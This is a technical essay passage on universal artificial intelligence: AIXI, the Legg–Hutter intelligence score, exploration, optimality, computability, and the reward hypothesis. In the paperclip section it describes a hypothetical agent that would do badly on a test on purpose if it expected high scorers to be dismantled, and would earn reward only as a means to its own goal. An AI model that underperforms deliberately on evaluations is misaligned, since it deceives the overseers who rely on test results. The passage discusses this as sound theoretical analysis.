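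The sum runs over every percept e that might come next, and r is the reward in e. The maximum runs over the actions a′ available after e. Because the agent controls its actions but not its percepts, the formula maximises over actions and averages over percepts. AIXI takes the action with the largest Q(h, a) and may break ties arbitrarily.

The right-hand side contains Q again, one cycle later. Substituting the definition repeatedly, up to some final cycle m, gives the long form of the AIXI equation, which *AIXIjs* (2017), a description of demonstration software for such agents, presents "in all its incomputable glory":

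aₖ = argmax Σ max Σ … max Σ (rₖ₊₁ + … + rₘ) · Σ 2^(−length(p))

"argmax" means the action for which the rest of the expression is largest. The alternating maxima and sums run over future actions and percepts. The final sum runs over every program p that outputs exactly the percepts in question when given the actions. Programs that fail to reproduce the past percepts are excluded from this sum, so no separate step is needed to update the weights.

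Such planning takes an enormous amount of computation. With two actions and ten possible percepts, there are 20 continuations after one cycle and about ten trillion after ten.

### Whether to try an unknown lever

Planning matters most when an action brings information as well as reward. Suppose an agent pulls one of two levers each round. It knows that the first lever always gives a reward of 0.6. It has never tried the second, and assigns a probability of 0.25 to that lever always giving a reward of 1 and 0.75 to it always giving 0. Pulling the second lever once would show which is true.

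With 10 rounds left, trying the unknown lever brings a total of 10 if it pays. If it doesn't, the agent wastes one round and earns 0.6 in each of the other nine, or 5.4. The expected total is 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 5.4 = 6.55, more than the 6 from the familiar lever. With 2 rounds left, the same calculation gives 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.95, less than the familiar lever's 1.2.

| Rounds left | Keep to the familiar lever | Try the unknown lever first |
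|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.20 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 2.40 | 2.35 |
| 5 | 3.00 | 3.05 |
| 10 | 6.00 | 6.55 |

A single pull of the unknown lever yields only 0.25 on average, less than half as much as the familiar one. The agent should still try it if at least five rounds remain, because it can keep pulling the lever if it gives a reward and abandon it if it doesn't.

An agent that knew the answer in advance would average 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 6 = 7 over 10 rounds. An agent that has to find it out can average at most 6.55, which is 0.45 less.

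AIXI makes this kind of calculation for every action. Some learning programs receive a bonus for anything new, but AIXI's equation has no such bonus. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Legg and Hutter, explains that AIXI explores only when it expects the information to be useful, and stops once it is certain enough about its environment.

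### Why no agent scores higher

The proof that AIXI has the highest score consists of swapping the order of two sums. Take histories h of some fixed length. The probability that a policy π and an environment μ together produce h is π(h) · μ(h), where π(h) multiplies the probabilities of all the actions in h and μ(h) those of all the percepts. Let R(h) be the total reward in h. Then

Υ(π) = Σ w(μ) · V(μ, π)
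= Σ w(μ) · Σ π(h) · μ(h) · R(h)
= Σ π(h) · (Σ w(μ) · μ(h)) · R(h)
= Σ π(h) · ξ(h) · R(h)
= V(ξ, π)

Total reward is finite, so the result also holds in the limit, for an interaction that never ends. An agent's Legg–Hutter score is therefore its value in a single environment, the universal mixture. AIXI is defined as the policy with the highest value in that environment, so no policy can have a higher score.

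The weights add up to less than 1, so ξ is not quite a probability distribution. This doesn't affect the ranking, because dividing every score by the sum of the weights leaves the order unchanged.

Even AIXI can't get a perfect score. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter point out that the class of environments includes one that never gives reward and another that always gives the maximum, so every agent's score lies strictly between 0 and 1. AIXI's "twin sister", which makes the same forecasts but chooses actions to minimise reward, gets the lowest possible score.

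The theorem shows that no learning method can score higher than AIXI. This isn't independent evidence that AIXI is intelligent or that the score measures intelligence, because the score derives from a ranking that Hutter had built around AIXI's equations. Anyone who doubts the weights or the use of rewards will doubt AIXI's top ranking for the same reasons.

### The 2007 class and the later one

Most later theorems about AIXI use a larger class of environments than the 2007 score does, and bring back discounting, as Leike and Hutter note.

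The larger class avoids a technical problem with Legg and Hutter's list of computable environments. No program can produce exactly that list, because no program can determine in general which candidates will keep supplying probabilities and which will get stuck. The larger class includes those that get stuck, requiring only that a program can approximate each probability with estimates that rise towards the true value. The universal mixture also meets this requirement, so it belongs to the class.

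In an environment that can get stuck, the probabilities of the next percept may add up to less than 1. The shortfall could represent the chance that the environment ends or the agent dies, though Leike and Hutter regard it mainly as a technical device. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI to goals other than total reward and examines the death interpretation in detail.

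The maximality proof works for either class, since it uses nothing but the weighted sum.

### Three meanings of "optimal"

In 2007, Legg and Hutter wrote that researchers had proved many strong optimality properties for AIXI. The term "optimality" covers three different properties, and they have held up very differently since then.

The maximality proof shows that AIXI is best on average under its own starting weights. Genewein and colleagues say this is the precise sense in which AIXI is optimal, and that it doesn't earn the highest reward in every environment. In the lever example, the agent that tries the unknown lever does worse than a more cautious agent in three cases out of four. AIXI's optimality also depends on the weights, and some choices of reference machine produce weights that make it behave very badly.

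Pareto optimality does not distinguish AIXI from other policies, though it seems to avoid this dependence. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI has this property. Leike and Hutter then proved that every policy has it, including one that acts at random and one that never does anything.

Whenever two policies act differently, some environment rewards only the first policy's choice. This fact makes every ranking of agents a trade-off, and Leike and Hutter's proof relies on it too. They call such an environment a "buddy environment" of the first policy. The second policy does worse there, so it can't do at least as well as the first everywhere. The buddy environment is computable even if the policy isn't, because its program needs to contain only one finite history and one action. Pareto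 optimality therefore doesn't distinguish AIXI from any other policy.

AIXI lacks the third property, asymptotic optimality. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in any environment, it eventually does as well as any agent could from its current position. Hutter conjectured that AIXI satisfies a weak form of this, in which the average shortfall over time shrinks to zero, but Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010. According to *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011), by Tor Lattimore and Hutter, the key idea of the proof was to show that AIXI eventually stops exploring.

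This can happen with the levers. Suppose the game never ends, the agent discounts by a factor of 0.95 per round, and there is only a 5% chance that the unknown lever gives a reward of 1 every round; otherwise it gives nothing. On a scale where a reward of 1 in every round is worth 1, the familiar lever is worth 0.6. Trying the unknown lever first is worth 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.6, or about 0.59, so the agent pulls the familiar one. It learns nothing about the unknown lever, so it faces the same calculation next round and makes the same choice. The agent therefore gets 0.6 per round forever, even if the unknown lever would have given 1.

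The agent can fail even though it gave the truth a positive weight from the start. In *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012), Peter Sunehag and Hutter note that this can happen even with a finite number of deterministic hypotheses. They propose an agent that instead acts on the most favourable hypothesis it hasn't yet ruled out. This agent would pull the unknown lever at once, and with finitely many hypotheses it reaches optimal behaviour.

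These results also correct the 2007 paper, in which Legg and Hutter wrote that AIXI converges to optimal performance wherever a general agent could. The theorem they cite is narrower, because it applies only to an agent whose mixture is limited to a class of environments in which a single policy can converge to optimal behaviour in every environment. Leike and Hutter point out that the class of all computable environments doesn't meet this requirement, so the theorem guarantees nothing for AIXI.

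AIXI's failure to converge may not be a fault, however. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* shows that weakly asymptotically optimal agents exist for some ways of discounting, including geometric discounting, but not for others. These agents have to keep exploring. BayesExp, which Lattimore designed by adding exploration to AIXI's method, must sometimes take actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) argues that such exploration eventually destroys or incapacitates an agent if its world makes that possible. By comparison, AIXI's decision to stop exploring "seems like reasonable behavior".

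Asymptotic optimality also has little to do with the Legg–Hutter score. The score measures value from the first cycle, and with a discount factor of 0.95 the first 100 cycles account for more than 99% of the total weight. An agent that earned nothing in those cycles and then behaved perfectly forever could be asymptotically optimal, yet its value would be below 0.01 in every environment.

### What a program can and can't approximate

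AIXI's forecasts depend on K, which no program can compute exactly. But K is limit computable, meaning that a program can produce estimates that eventually settle on the right value. In *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015), Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI's choice of action is not even limit computable.

Part of the reason is that two actions can have exactly the same expected reward. As a program refines its estimates for both, the higher estimate may keep switching between them, so its choice never settles. If any action within a small margin ε of the best is good enough, the program can keep its current choice until another action is ahead by more than ε, and it eventually stops switching. Leike and Hutter show that this nearly optimal version of AIXI is limit computable. They argue that any ideal of a perfect agent should be limit computable, which would make this version a better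 ideal than AIXI itself. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) also describes a limit computable version of BayesExp.

Even so, no program can find a nearly optimal policy and verify that it is nearly optimal. For any ε, some finite table scores within ε of AIXI, and some program prints that table, but there is no general procedure for identifying such a table.

Practical approximations simplify both prediction and planning. The best-known is MC-AIXI-CTW, by Joel Veness and colleagues. According to *AIXIjs*, it replaces the mixture over all programs with one over models that predict the next symbol from a limited number of preceding ones, giving simpler models more weight. It plans by sampling possible futures at random instead of going through them all. Such an agent can run on an ordinary computer, but it can't represent patterns that depend on symbols further back than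 its models use.

Other algorithms approach AIXI itself as they get more computing time. Genewein and colleagues consider them impractical, because the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing resources to gain intelligence steadily. Each extra bit of program length doubles the number of programs to try.

They also suggest a looser connection with current AI. Training a large model to predict text from the internet compresses that text, so it might count as a limited approximation of universal prediction. Planning software on top of the model would then supply the planning half of AIXI. They leave open how closely today's agents fit this description, and concede that the theory hasn't been the main driver of modern AI. The comparison is an interpretation of methods that already worked and were not derived from the AIXI equation.

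### An agent outside its own class

No program can compute AIXI, so the environments in its class can contain people, animals and computers, but not a second AIXI. If two AIXI agents play a game against each other, each faces an environment that none of its hypotheses describes, so the guarantee that its forecasts will become accurate no longer applies.

Adding the missing policy to the class doesn't help, as Meulemans and colleagues explain with an example of two players. If player 1 adds player 2's policy to its hypotheses, its mixture changes, and so does its own best policy. Player 2 must then add this new policy, which changes player 2's policy in turn. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a class of hypotheses that already contains the policies of the agents that plan with it.

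One solution uses an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no program can. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can consult the same oracle, such as whether a given program outputs 1 with more than a certain probability. Benja Fallenstein and colleagues proved in 2015 that consistent reflective oracles exist. If the hypotheses are programs with access to such an oracle, rather than ordinary programs, an AIXI-like agent falls within its own hypothesis class.

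Meulemans and colleagues put the agent inside the world it predicts. AIXI's hypotheses take its actions as inputs from outside, and AIXI updates their weights only when it receives a percept. Their embedded agent has hypotheses about whole universes, which generate its actions as well as its percepts. It therefore treats its own actions as evidence about the universe it is in, including how agents like it behave.

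This can change what the agent does. Suppose two identical agents choose at the same time whether to cooperate. Each gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if neither does. If only one cooperates, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.9. Classical game theory treats the two choices as independent, so each agent scores higher by refusing, whatever the other does. An embedded agent that expects its twin to make the same choice compares 0.6 with 0.2, so it cooperates.

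Meulemans and colleagues also prove that a universal predictor can include, among its hypotheses, programs that use the predictor itself. This gives a second solution to the grain-of-truth problem. Like reflective oracles, it makes the theory consistent, but the agent is still not computable.

The Legg–Hutter score has the same gap as AIXI. Its environments can include very good computable approximations of AIXI, but never AIXI itself, and all of its environments take the agent's actions as inputs from outside. The score doesn't directly measure an agent's ability to cooperate with a twin on the grounds that the twin's choice will probably match its own.

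### Learning without a model of the world

AIXI chooses its actions by modelling its environment and searching through possible futures. Many practical learning programs do neither. These "model-free" programs learn from experience how much reward tends to follow each action, and choose accordingly. Until recently nobody had shown that a model-free agent could be optimal in a setting as general as AIXI's. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes one, called AIQI, that is optimal under certain conditions.

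AIQI applies universal prediction to its own future rewards. For each available action, it estimates the total reward over the next H cycles. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally acts at random. The agent has to wait H cycles to learn the actual total, so it records these totals only at intervals of at least H cycles. This ensures that every total it needs is complete when it makes a forecast.

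Kim and Lee prove that AIQI eventually stays within any chosen margin ε of the best possible value, provided that its predictors include the truth about its own future rewards. This is again a grain-of-truth condition, and reflective oracles can satisfy it. For a margin of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.95, their theorem allows at most one random action in 2,000 cycles and requires forecasts of at least 149 cycles ahead. AIXI can't match this result because it is deterministic, and Lattimore and Hutter had shown that no deterministic policy can guarantee a margin below ¼ in every computable environment.

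Because AIQI takes random actions, it is certain to try the unknown one of the two levers eventually, while AIXI may never do so. But AIQI would also eventually take a fatal action if one were available. AIQI also learns less from the experience of others. If another policy has produced the history so far, AIQI, unlike AIXI, may learn how well that policy does after each action instead of how well it could do itself.

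AIQI also comes arbitrarily close to AIXI's performance in the universal mixture, but again only in the long run. The proof sets no limit on how much reward AIQI loses while learning, so it doesn't show that AIQI's Legg–Hutter score is high.

### Comparing AIXI with trained models

Genewein and colleagues argue that AIXI should be compared with a large language model's architecture and training procedure together, not with the trained model, because AIXI is a learning algorithm that starts without any data. The fair measure is the total reward each collects over its whole lifetime. To compare AIXI with a trained model, one should first give AIXI the same training data.

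The definition doesn't require this. A trained model is a policy like any other, so it has a Legg–Hutter score, and everything it learned beforehand counts towards that score. The maximality proof still applies, so even an AIXI that has never seen any data scores at least as high as the model. But the model would easily beat that AIXI on a test of English comprehension, because AIXI would first have to learn English. Genewein and colleagues note that a specialised algorithm may beat AIXI on a particular set of benchmarks even when both have the same data. They expect AIXI to overtake it only as the set of tasks broadens towards all computable ones.

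## In what sense the definition is independent of goals

An agent's Legg–Hutter score depends only on its policy and on the weighted environments, neither of which specifies what the agent wants. The definition favours no particular goal and covers an enormous range of them. But equally capable agents with different aims can get different scores, because an agent that doesn't care about the reward signal can score very badly however capable it is.

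### The goal as part of the task

Every environment splits into dynamics, D, and a reward function, R. If h is the history so far, the probability of the next observation o and reward r is

μ(o, r | h) = D(o | h) · R(r | h, o)

D gives the probability of each observation, and R gives the probability of each reward given that observation. In most examples R is a deterministic rule, such as "a dollar for a correct guess". *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) makes the same division for a simpler kind of environment. The dynamics consist of a set of states, a starting state, a set of actions, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. A reward function assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each pair of state and action.

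The same dynamics can go with different reward functions, as in the two versions of the Two Coins Game. Suppose an agent sits in front of a lamp that starts off. In each of four rounds, it can press a switch that toggles the lamp or it can wait, and it then sees the lamp. One reward function could give the agent ¼ for each round in which the lamp is on, another for each round in which it is off, and a third for each round in which it has just changed.

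| Agent | Pays for "on" | Pays for "off" | Pays for "changed" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never presses | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Presses once, then waits | 1 | 0 | ¼ | 1¼ |
| Always presses | ½ | ½ | 1 | 2 |
| Learns from its rewards | 1 | ¾ | ¾ | 2½ |

The learner presses in round 1. If the press brings no reward, the learner presses again to turn the lamp off and then waits. If the press brings a reward, the learner waits in round 2 to see whether the rewards continue, and goes back to pressing if they don't.

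The lamp works identically in all three tasks, so an agent can find out which task it faces only from its rewards. The other agents ignore their rewards, and no such agent can get a total reward above 2, because in every round exactly one of "on" and "off" gives a reward of ¼ and "changed" can add at most another ¼.

The learner's narrow goal in all three tasks is to collect reward, but its broad goal is to keep the lamp on in one task, keep it off in another, and switch it back and forth in the third. Legg and Hutter describe the broad goal as "implicitly defined by the environment", so testing an agent in a particular way only requires specifying an environment. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* applies this to practical work such as translating documents or analysing protein folding, where one gets a general-purpose AI to do the task by constructing an environment that rewards it for doing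 so.

In this framework, an agent's body and possessions are also part of the environment, and the agent contributes only its policy. A rich person can achieve more than a poor one, but the money is part of the environment's dynamics.

Because the goal is communicated through rewards, the learner has to find out what is rewarded, and it misses two rewards of ¼ while doing so. Legg and Hutter acknowledge this difficulty in animal experiments, where learning what the task is gets mixed up with solving it. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) describes a variant of their definition, "pragmatic general intelligence", in which the agent also receives a goal as input. An agent that knew the goal from the start could get a total reward of 3 in the lamp tasks. The variant also has a separate weight for each goal in each environment, so its user could decide that making a lamp flicker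 isn't a goal worth testing. In the Legg–Hutter score, a single weight covers both the dynamics and the reward function.

Giving an agent a goal doesn't guarantee that the agent will pursue it, however. The same is true of giving it rewards.

### What "independent of goals" could mean

People who call the definition independent of goals might mean any of these claims:

- The formula contains no particular goal.
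- The score covers every computable reward function.
- An agent's score is unaffected by what the agent itself wants.

The Legg–Hutter formula contains no particular goal. A chess rating presupposes the goal of winning at chess, and the Turing test presupposes the goal of passing for human, but the formula contains only policies, environments, program lengths and values.

The score also covers every computable reward function that respects the cap on total reward. If one program computes the dynamics and another computes the rewards, a program that runs both computes the whole environment, so that environment is in the class. The class therefore includes environments that reward making paperclips, destroying them, or humming in a certain key. Every environment in the class has a positive weight, though the weights are very unequal.

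What the agent itself wants does affect its score, though. Armstrong and Mindermann's paper supplies a convenient way to show this, because its subject is how to infer what people want from what they do. It represents a person as a pair: a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which is whatever turns those wants into a policy. The planner includes all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. Let G be what an agent wants and p its planner, so that its policy π is p(G). The score is then

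Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(D, R)) · V(D, R, p(G))

The environment's reward function, R, determines how much reward the agent gets, while the agent's own reward function, G, determines what it tries to do. If G is "collect as much reward as possible", the agent uses all its skill to get reward from R. With any other G, the same planner may get much less. Legg and Hutter's formula includes π but not G, so readers can easily miss that π depends on G.

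Legg and Hutter tacitly conceded that an agent's aims matter when they exempted agents that are trying to fail from their ranking, because they wouldn't have needed this exception otherwise.

### An agent that wants only paperclips

Suppose an agent predicts and plans extremely well, but its only final goal is for as many paperclips as possible to exist, a stock example in discussions of AI. The lamp tasks contain no paperclips, and nothing the agent does there affects how many exist. It understands the lamp as well as the learner does, but has no reason to prefer pressing to waiting. If it waits when it has no preference, it totals 1, the lowest result in the table.

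An agent whose goal is to make paperclips can score even worse when the environment lets it make them. Suppose an environment has two levers and lasts ten rounds. The left lever gives a reward of 0.1, and the right lever gives no reward but produces a paperclip. An agent whose goal is reward pulls the left lever ten times and has a value of 1. The paperclip agent pulls the right lever ten times and has a value of 0, although it has fully achieved its goal.

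Now suppose that every pull of the left lever also adds one percentage point to the agent's chance of receiving, at the end, a factory that will make F paperclips. A left pull is then worth F/100 paperclips to the agent, and a right pull is still worth one. If F is below 100, the agent behaves as before. If F is 1,000, it pulls the left lever every time, expecting 100 paperclips instead of 10. Its value is now 1, the same as that of the agent that wants reward for its own sake.

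A paperclip agent pursues reward as a means when it expects, rightly or wrongly, that the actions that earn reward will bring more paperclips than the alternatives. If it were convinced that an unseen examiner gives factories to high scorers, it would try to earn rewards from the lamp as well. If it never lost that belief, it could have the same policy as an agent that wants only reward, and therefore the same score. If it instead expected the examiner to dismantle high scorers, it would do badly on purpose. The simplest environments contain no evidence for or against an examiner, so the agent's score in them depends heavily on the beliefs it starts with, and two equally skilled paperclip agents could end up at opposite ends of the scale.

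### A child who doesn't care about puzzles

The same problem arises in ordinary intelligence testing. Suppose a child could solve 36 of the 40 puzzles in a test but finds them boring and ticks boxes at random. With eight possible answers to each puzzle, the child will get about five right. A psychologist who noticed the boredom would discard the result, because the test is meant to measure what the child can do.

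The Legg–Hutter score makes no such allowance. If the child is equally indifferent to rewards everywhere, a low score is the correct one.

Suppose the psychologist then offers a sweet for each right answer, and the child solves 36 puzzles. In the formal framework a reward is only a number, and somebody has to decide how to deliver it to the child. A child who sees the number on a screen has a different policy from one who receives it in sweets, so they are different agents with different scores. Legg and Hutter mention a related danger, that people will base animal tests on human senses, movements and motivations. Rats, for instance, learn some relationships much more easily by smell than through other senses. A rat will presumably also do better on a test when the reward is food rather than praise.

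In reply to cases like the bored child, Legg and Hutter allow that an agent might be intelligent "in an abstract sense" without having an objective, or without wanting to use its intelligence in a way that affects its environment. But they argue that such intelligence would be unobservable and would make no practical difference.

That answer is fair for an agent that never does anything, but it doesn't fit the paperclip agent, which may fill warehouses with paperclips, or the child, who may beat every adult in the family at cards. Their intelligence has visible effects that the reward signal doesn't measure, and in the paperclip agent's case the practical consequences could be considerable.

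### Capacity or performance

People distinguish between what someone can do and what they actually do. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, apply this distinction to AI. They propose that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". They take no position on whether models are agents, so they need a technical meaning for "tried", and they spend much of the paper defining it for language models.

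By this standard the bored child can solve the puzzles, and the paperclip agent can earn rewards from the lamp. The Legg–Hutter score instead measures performance, because the formula adds up the rewards that an agent can expect to collect given how it actually behaves. The informal definition refers to an agent's "ability to achieve goals", which sounds like a capacity. The difference hardly matters for AIXI and the simple learning agents, because they all try to earn reward in every environment, but it does matter for agents with other aims.

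The two approaches also differ in what they count as the subject of the test. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its core mathematical function. They treat the instructions that a developer inserts before a conversation and the procedure for choosing among likely words as background conditions, which an evaluator can vary to find out what the model can do. In Legg and Hutter's framework, the instructions and the procedure are part of the agent, like the adapters used with ARC-AGI-3.

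One way to turn the Legg–Hutter score into a measure of capacity would be to keep the agent's planner, replace its goal with collecting reward, and score the resulting policy. The paperclip agent's score would then reflect its skill. But this requires separating the planner from the goal, and Armstrong and Mindermann prove that a policy doesn't determine how to separate them. For any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that turns that reward function into that policy, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the same policy.

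Three descriptions perfectly fit the behaviour of the agent that never touches the lamp. It might want the lamp off and plan well, want the lamp on and plan as badly as possible, or want nothing and have a habit of waiting. These descriptions imply very different capacities. If the agent adopted the goal of collecting reward, it would do about as well as the learner under the first description, avoid reward wherever it could under the second, and keep waiting under the third.

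Observing the agent in more environments doesn't remove the ambiguity, which remains even for an observer who knows the whole policy. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that Occam's razor, applied by favouring the combination of planner and goal with the shortest program, can't remove it either. Any program for the true planner and goal also generates the policy, and it takes only a few more bits to turn the policy into a fixed habit. A description of the agent as just following that habit is therefore always among the simplest. This part of their argument is only semi-formal, and it assumes a reasonable reference machine.

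People nevertheless judge each other's aims and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions they could not have derived from behaviour alone. The psychologist with the sweets, for example, assumes that children generally like sweets. A measure of capacity would need similar assumptions about every possible agent, or a way to look inside the agent to find its goal. Legg and Hutter wanted a definition that needs neither, so theirs measures performance. They acknowledged this, describing their view of intelligence as "performance orientated".

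### Allowing punishments

In the 2007 definition, rewards are never negative, so even an agent that tries to fail gets a total of at least 0. Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, allow rewards between −1 and 1 and call the negative ones punishments. They justify this by citing Legg and Hutter's own wish to make the class of environments as large as possible. Every agent's expected total reward in each environment must still converge, now to a value between −1 and 1. This excludes, for example, an environment whose rewards alternate between +1 and −1 forever.

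A negative reward is not necessarily a punishment. If someone subtracted 1 from every reward, all rewards would be 0 or less, but an agent with perfect knowledge of its environment would act as before, because the same action would still be best. The exception is an agent that can end the interaction. As Alexander and Hutter point out, one should never leave a slot machine that always pays between 0 and 1 dollars, but should immediately leave one that always pays between −1 and 0. Their results are about a more drastic change, reversing the sign of every reward, which makes the best outcome the worst.

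They define the dual of an agent as the agent that acts as the original would if every reward in its history had the opposite sign. It seeks punishment with the same ingenuity that the original applies to seeking reward. The dual of an environment is the same environment with all its rewards reversed. If an agent and an environment are both replaced by their duals, the actions and observations stay the same and every reward changes sign. Writing π′ and μ′ for the duals,

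V(μ′, π′) = −V(μ, π)

An example with two rounds and two actions, a and b, shows how this affects scores. Environment 1 gives +½ for a and −½ for b, and its dual, environment 2, reverses these rewards. Both environments have the same weight. The learner starts with a, repeats its action after a reward, and switches after a punishment. Its dual also starts with a, but switches after a reward and repeats its action after a punishment.

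| Agent | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always plays a | ½ + ½ = 1 | −½ − ½ = −1 | 0 |
| Learner | ½ + ½ = 1 | −½ + ½ = 0 | +1 |
| Learner's dual | ½ − ½ = 0 | −½ − ½ = −1 | −1 |

Each total must be multiplied by the environments' weight. In the first round no agent knows which environment it is in, so every agent's gains in one cancel its losses in the other. The agents differ only in how they use what they learn from the first reward. The agent that always plays *a* ignores that reward, and its total gain in one environment equals its total loss in the other.

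This cancellation depends on equal weights. If environment 1 had a weight of ¼ and environment 2 a weight of ⅛, always playing a would score ⅛ without any learning. The learner would score ¼ and its dual −⅛, so their scores would no longer be equal and opposite.

Alexander and Hutter therefore look for reference machines on which every environment has the same complexity as its dual. They call these machines symmetric and show how to make one from any ordinary reference machine. On the new machine, every program starts with an extra bit, written POS or NEG. After POS, the machine runs the rest of the program as usual. After NEG, it reverses the rewards in the history, runs the rest of the program, and reverses the resulting reward. Each program for an environment then has a counterpart of the same length for the dual environment. Legg and Joel Veness had used an extra bit in the same way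 in 2013.

On a symmetric machine, an agent's dual has exactly the negative of the agent's score:

Υ(π′) = −Υ(π)

The proof pairs each environment with its dual, as in the table. It follows that every agent that ignores rewards scores 0. Reversing the rewards does not change how such an agent behaves, so it is its own dual, and its score must equal its own negative.

A symmetric machine makes the definition more even-handed between goals, because it gives the same weight to rewarding an outcome and to punishing it. But only an agent that responds to rewards can have a positive score, however capable it is at pursuing goals of its own. A paperclip agent that ignores rewards scores exactly 0, the same as an agent that acts at random. Deep Blue also scores 0 if its moves depend only on the board, because every version of chess that rewards winning is matched by an equally weighted version that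 punishes it, and Deep Blue would win in both. A chatbot that followed written instructions perfectly but ignored the reward signal would also score 0.

### Two symmetry conditions that turn out to be one

The result that an agent's dual scores the negative of the agent's own score may seem a lot to demand of a measure of intelligence. Alexander, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence*, compared it with a condition that looks much weaker. They call an agent self-dual if reversing all rewards would never change what it does. All reward-ignoring agents are self-dual, and so is an agent that reacts to the size of a reward but not to its sign. Their two conditions are:

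- Weak symmetry: every self-dual agent scores 0.
- Strong symmetry: the dual of every agent scores the negative of that agent's score.

Each condition provably implies the other for any measure that is a weighted sum of values across environments, not just for one that uses the Legg–Hutter weights.

Strong symmetry implies weak symmetry, since a self-dual agent's score must equal its own negative and so be 0. The proof of the converse uses an agent that tosses a fair coin before it starts, then acts as π throughout if the coin lands heads and as π's dual throughout if it lands tails. Reversing the rewards swaps the roles of heads and tails, so this mixture is self-dual, and by weak symmetry it scores 0. Its expected reward in every environment is the average of the expected rewards of π and its dual, so its score is the average of their scores. Since that average is 0, the dual's score is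 the negative of π's.

Alexander and Hutter had already used the coin as an informal argument in 2021. It is hard to make rigorous because a formal agent's policy depends only on the history, so the agent has nowhere to store the result of the toss. Alexander and colleagues solve this with a mixture that calculates from its past actions the probability that it is acting as each agent, and sets the probabilities of its next action accordingly. In the two-round case, the learner and its dual both start with a, so the first action doesn't indicate which of them is acting. After a reward or a punishment, one of them would play a and the other b. The mixture therefore plays a and then picks at random, and its total is 0.

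The equivalence bears on which reference machines are reasonable, a question Leike and Hutter had left open. Anyone who thinks that self-dual agents should score 0 has to accept that some agents have negative intelligence, because the learner's score is positive and its dual's score must therefore be negative. Alexander and colleagues regard this as some justification for preferring symmetric machines. It will persuade people who already think of intelligence as performance. But someone who wants to measure capacity will reject weak symmetry, since a brilliant paperclip agent may be self-dual, and the theorem then gives them no reason to accept the rest.

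### Whether intelligence can be negative

Alexander and Hutter expected negative intelligence to be the main objection to their extension. They argue that if intelligence measures the average reward an agent earns across many environments, an agent that reliably earns punishments should have negative intelligence.

The objection has some force, because doing everything wrong takes skill. Someone guessing on a true–false test of 20 questions would get every answer wrong about once in a million attempts, exactly as often as they would get every answer right. A person who gets them all wrong therefore probably knew the answers and chose to give the wrong ones. For this reason, Alexander and Hutter consider the absolute value of the score as an alternative, under which an agent and its dual are equally intelligent. They say this would fit better with Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which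 holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. They do not choose between the two measures, but describe the original score as measuring performance and its absolute value as measuring the ability to push rewards consistently to an extreme in either direction.

In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, a negative scorer could be a good planner that wants punishment or a perfectly bad planner that wants reward. We can't tell from behaviour which description is right, because both give the same policy. The programs for the two descriptions are also about equally long. Either way, reversing the sign of every reward would turn the agent into a high scorer.

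To do that, one would have to know that the score was negative, and there may be no general way to find out. Alexander and Hutter describe a symmetric machine on which no program can determine the sign of every agent's score, even if the program is allowed to fail when the score is 0. The machine gives almost all the weight to one environment and its dual. The environment gives a reward of 0.01 and waits for the agent to enter a computer program. It then gives a reward of −0.51, runs the program, and gives a reward of 1 if the program ever stops. Suppose an agent enters a certain program if its first reward is positive and otherwise does nothing. Its total reward is 0.5 if the program stops and −0.5 if it doesn't, and in the dual environment it gets −0.01. The sign of its score therefore shows whether the program stops, and Turing proved that no procedure can determine that for all programs.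 It is an open question whether the sign is computable on some other symmetric machine.

Taking the absolute value helps only agents that want punishment as consistently as others want reward. An agent that seeks reward in half of its environments and punishment in the rest could still end up near 0. Taking the absolute value in each environment before adding up would be worse, because in the two-round case the agent that always plays *a* would total 2 and the learner only 1. The paperclip agent gains nothing from taking absolute values, because the absolute value of 0 is 0.

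## Which goals a reward signal can represent

The Legg–Hutter score covers every computable reward function that respects the cap on total reward, so it covers every goal only if such functions can represent every goal. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, proposed the general form of this assumption, the reward hypothesis, in 2004. Under this hypothesis, anything people mean by a goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected sum of a reward signal.

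To state this exactly, treat a goal as a ranking of policies. For every goal and every dynamics, there must be a reward function such that, for any two policies A and B,

A serves the goal better than B exactly when E_A(r₁ + r₂ + …) > E_B(r₁ + r₂ + …)

E_A is the average over all histories that policy A could produce. Legg and Hutter's definition also requires rewards to be computable, never negative, and never more than 1 in total.

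### Rewards for whole histories

Suppose someone can walk to work and back by a north or a south route, and wants to come home by a different route from the one they took to work. A reward that scores each leg separately can't represent this goal, because returning by the south route must earn more than returning by the north if they went out by the north, but less if they went out by the south. A reward that depends on both legs can represent it, for example one that is 1 if the two routes differ and 0 otherwise.

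*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that rewards that depend only on the present situation cannot express some tasks, and leaves rewards that depend on history for later work. Legg and Hutter's rewards may depend on everything that has happened so far. For example, their alternation environment rewards an action that differs from the previous one.

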